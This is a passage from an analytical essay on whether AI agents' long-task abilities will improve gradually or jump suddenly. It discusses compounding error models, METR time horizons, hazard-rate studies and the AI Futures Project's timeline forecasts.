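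He was right, though, that prompts and loops would not turn the models of 2023 into good agents, and his argument is still plausible for tasks that computers can't grade. METR's November report included some work that depends on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so they seem to be lagging on these tasks rather than stalling as he predicted. It is too early to judge the rest of his forecast, that a new approach will arrive in the 2030s and capability will then jump.

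## When adding agency would produce a sudden jump

Even if language models lack a separate system for agency, adding one would not necessarily cause a sudden jump. The size of the gain depends on how an agent's abilities combine. They might limit one another, multiply over many steps, or all rise together.

### The weakest part sets the limit

Suppose an agent's output on long tasks equals its lowest ability score. If it scores 90 for knowledge, 40 for memory and 20 for planning (made-up numbers), its output is 20. If developers raise planning to 90, output rises only to 40, because memory is now its lowest score. In this weakest-part model, the jump is as large as the gap between the lowest ability and the next lowest.

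The order of repairs matters too. If the developers had fixed memory first, output would have stayed at 20, and repairing planning later would have raised it straight to 90.

This model fits the several-functions view best. It also fits the separate-system view if everything except agency is already at 90. Someone who compares a language model to EVR implicitly assumes this case, the only one in which adding agency makes all the other abilities usable at once. Herd thought in 2023 that models also lacked memory for particular events, so by this reasoning improving executive function alone would have achieved little.

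Even a large gap doesn't guarantee a jump, because developers may close it gradually. Suppose knowledge and memory are both at 90, while planning starts at 20 and improves by 10 points with each release. Output then climbs from 20 to 90 over seven releases, even though planning is as separate from the other abilities as before. Developers have good reason to release these gradual improvements, since customers will pay for an agent that plans slightly better. A gap is more likely to close suddenly if a partly working planner is useless, or if nobody knows how to build a planner until someone has a new idea, as Ruthenis expects.

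Reinforcement learning could have closed the gap suddenly, but apparently it didn't. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have taken the best models to an eight-hour time horizon by August. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but he saw no very large jumps.

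The weakest-part model probably exaggerates the gaps, because abilities can partly replace one another. An agent that keeps good notes needs less memory, and one that has seen many similar tasks needs less planning.

### Small errors over many steps

In the compounding model, an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, so this chance is 50% when *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

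| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the feasible task ten times as long. A short test would hardly show the change: on 200 one-step questions, mistakes would fall from about two to usually none. A rise from 50 to 60 percent looks much more impressive on such a test, but it lengthens the feasible task by less than half a step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

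An agent's usefulness can therefore jump without the addition of any new part. Suppose a company will use an agent only if it completes at least 90 percent of its 100-step jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 37 percent of the jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes 90 percent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step is therefore enough for the company to start using the agent.

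The length of task an AI can complete can grow without a sudden jump. If its error rate halves at regular intervals, that length doubles at the same intervals, much as METR's time horizons have done. A sudden increase requires one change that removes most of the errors at once.

Better monitoring could be such a change. If an agent that is 99 percent accurate on each step learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the agent can complete tasks ten times as long. Time horizons have recently taken about a year to grow that much. This seems the best argument for a jump from a single addition, but it depends on how many mistakes the agent can recognise. Repairing half of them would only double the task length. Developers have been adding self-checking to scaffolds since AutoGPT, and the gains have been much smaller than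 tenfold, perhaps because models miss too many of their own errors.

The compounding model is compatible with all four views, since *p* could depend on a supervisor, general ability or the whole network. But it weakens one argument for a separate system, because an agent that does very well on short tasks can fail nearly all long ones simply by having more chances to fail.

### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

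Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. The agent's time horizon, *h*, then works like a half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

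Ord thought this rule fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The rule implies that an agent can reach 80 percent reliability on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found that the tasks had to be four to six times shorter than the horizon. In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Using a more flexible curve, he concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task continues, so agents do worse than he had thought on short tasks and better on very long ones.

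The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. The best public model in November had a 27-hour horizon. If such a model's risk of failure is constant, it should be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With the falling risk that Ord now slightly prefers, the limit is about a minute and a half. He calls such estimates deeply uncertain.

It is also doubtful that the risk falls at all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It would complete 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks (the average of 81 and 1 percent), while Ord's original rule predicts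 25 percent for two-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, even though its risk is constant within each task.

Running each task twice helps separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that both runs of a one-hour task succeed is 41 percent, the same as the chance of completing a two-hour task once. The agent would do better than that on the two-hour task if the risk fell during a task, and worse if it rose.

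Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's repeated runs and found no clear sign of falling risk in any model. In the older of two datasets, results for all five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, pointed to rising risk. In the newer one, that pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and METR's data cannot show whether that is true.

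Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step the same. They gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge. Most were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but the best of the smaller open models they tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

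To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. Models did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record was correct, but they also did worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers suggest that the models were continuing the pattern in the text they were given, as GPT-4 may have done in AutoGPT.

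This effect cannot explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake, because its record contained no mistakes until then. It matters more in ordinary work, where an agent can often still finish a task after one error if it doesn't make several more. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, removing the cause should increase the length of tasks an agent can complete by more than the improvement on a single step would suggest.

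Training models to reason seems to have removed the cause in this experiment. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were no less accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a related test, models had to add up many numbers in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a handful when it answered at once, while R1, the reasoning version, could add more than 100. That jump came from further training and written reasoning rather than from a separate executive. But it was measured on one artificial task, and writing out the working also helped models without this training.

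### Abilities that rise together

In the shared-growth model, one general ability drives everything that long tasks depend on. One agent might score 20 on memory, planning and monitoring, the next 40 on all three, and the one after that 60. The lowest score always equals the next lowest, so no agency overhang builds up.

This model follows from Duncan's theory. It also fits the distributed view if developers train the whole system on a broad enough range of tasks. But it is too simple for current AI models, since Guo and colleagues found that some were consistently better or worse agents than their other scores predicted. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that a common forecasting mistake is to assume that capabilities arrive together.

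As in the dinner example, shared growth can still look like agency suddenly appearing to someone who sees performance only on very easy and very hard tasks.

### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published some of the most widely discussed forecasts of rapid AI progress. These forecasts do not depend on AI missing an executive faculty. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group used a model to predict the date by extending METR's time horizons until they were long enough for the job.

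Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought by August that this method had serious weaknesses (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much the growth in horizons would accelerate. The update therefore added two more trends, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

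In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts because of new evidence about how much AI was contributing to AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that multiplier by November was less than 4 percent.

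They used six methods to predict when there would be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Basis of the forecast | Type | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| AI's judgement about research, or "research taste" | Trend | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Trend | Mid-2028 |
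| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Trend | Late 2027 |
| Speedup in software research for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Trend | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving AI | Feedback | 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to the 1.7 estimate | Feedback | February 2027 |

Four of the methods extend trends and two add feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The full model gives a later date when the researchers also fit it to a smaller speedup in May. None of the methods assumes that AI models lack a part that developers will suddenly add. All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

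Feedback could produce a jump even if every ability improved together. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, all the improvements after the first add up to only the size of the first. If *r* is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until something limits it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more useful research, and the research has to produce better AI. He thinks the recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage. It is less informative about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A shortage of computing power has not prevented the speedup so far, but it could later.

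Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Outsiders will find it hard to check the evidence that it will compound. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

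In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. If researchers become more productive, a company should also give them more computing power for experiments, and that could explain much of the faster progress. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI.

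When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But the question compared the best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answer probably understates the total benefit. His objection is a good reason to distrust the self-reports, but it does not show that the true speedup is small.

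Researchers also disagree about whether one slow ability will hold back the rest. In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold at a larger scale, which AI can practise because the larger experiment shows whether the choice was right. The other is telling whether a good test result reflects something valuable in the real world, which is much harder to check.

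If both skills improve at the same rate, his model predicts that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the predicted date moves to February 2029. He assumed the slower rate rather than measuring it. But judging what is valuable in the real world is close to the part of agency that EVR lost, and automatically graded training does little to teach that judgment.
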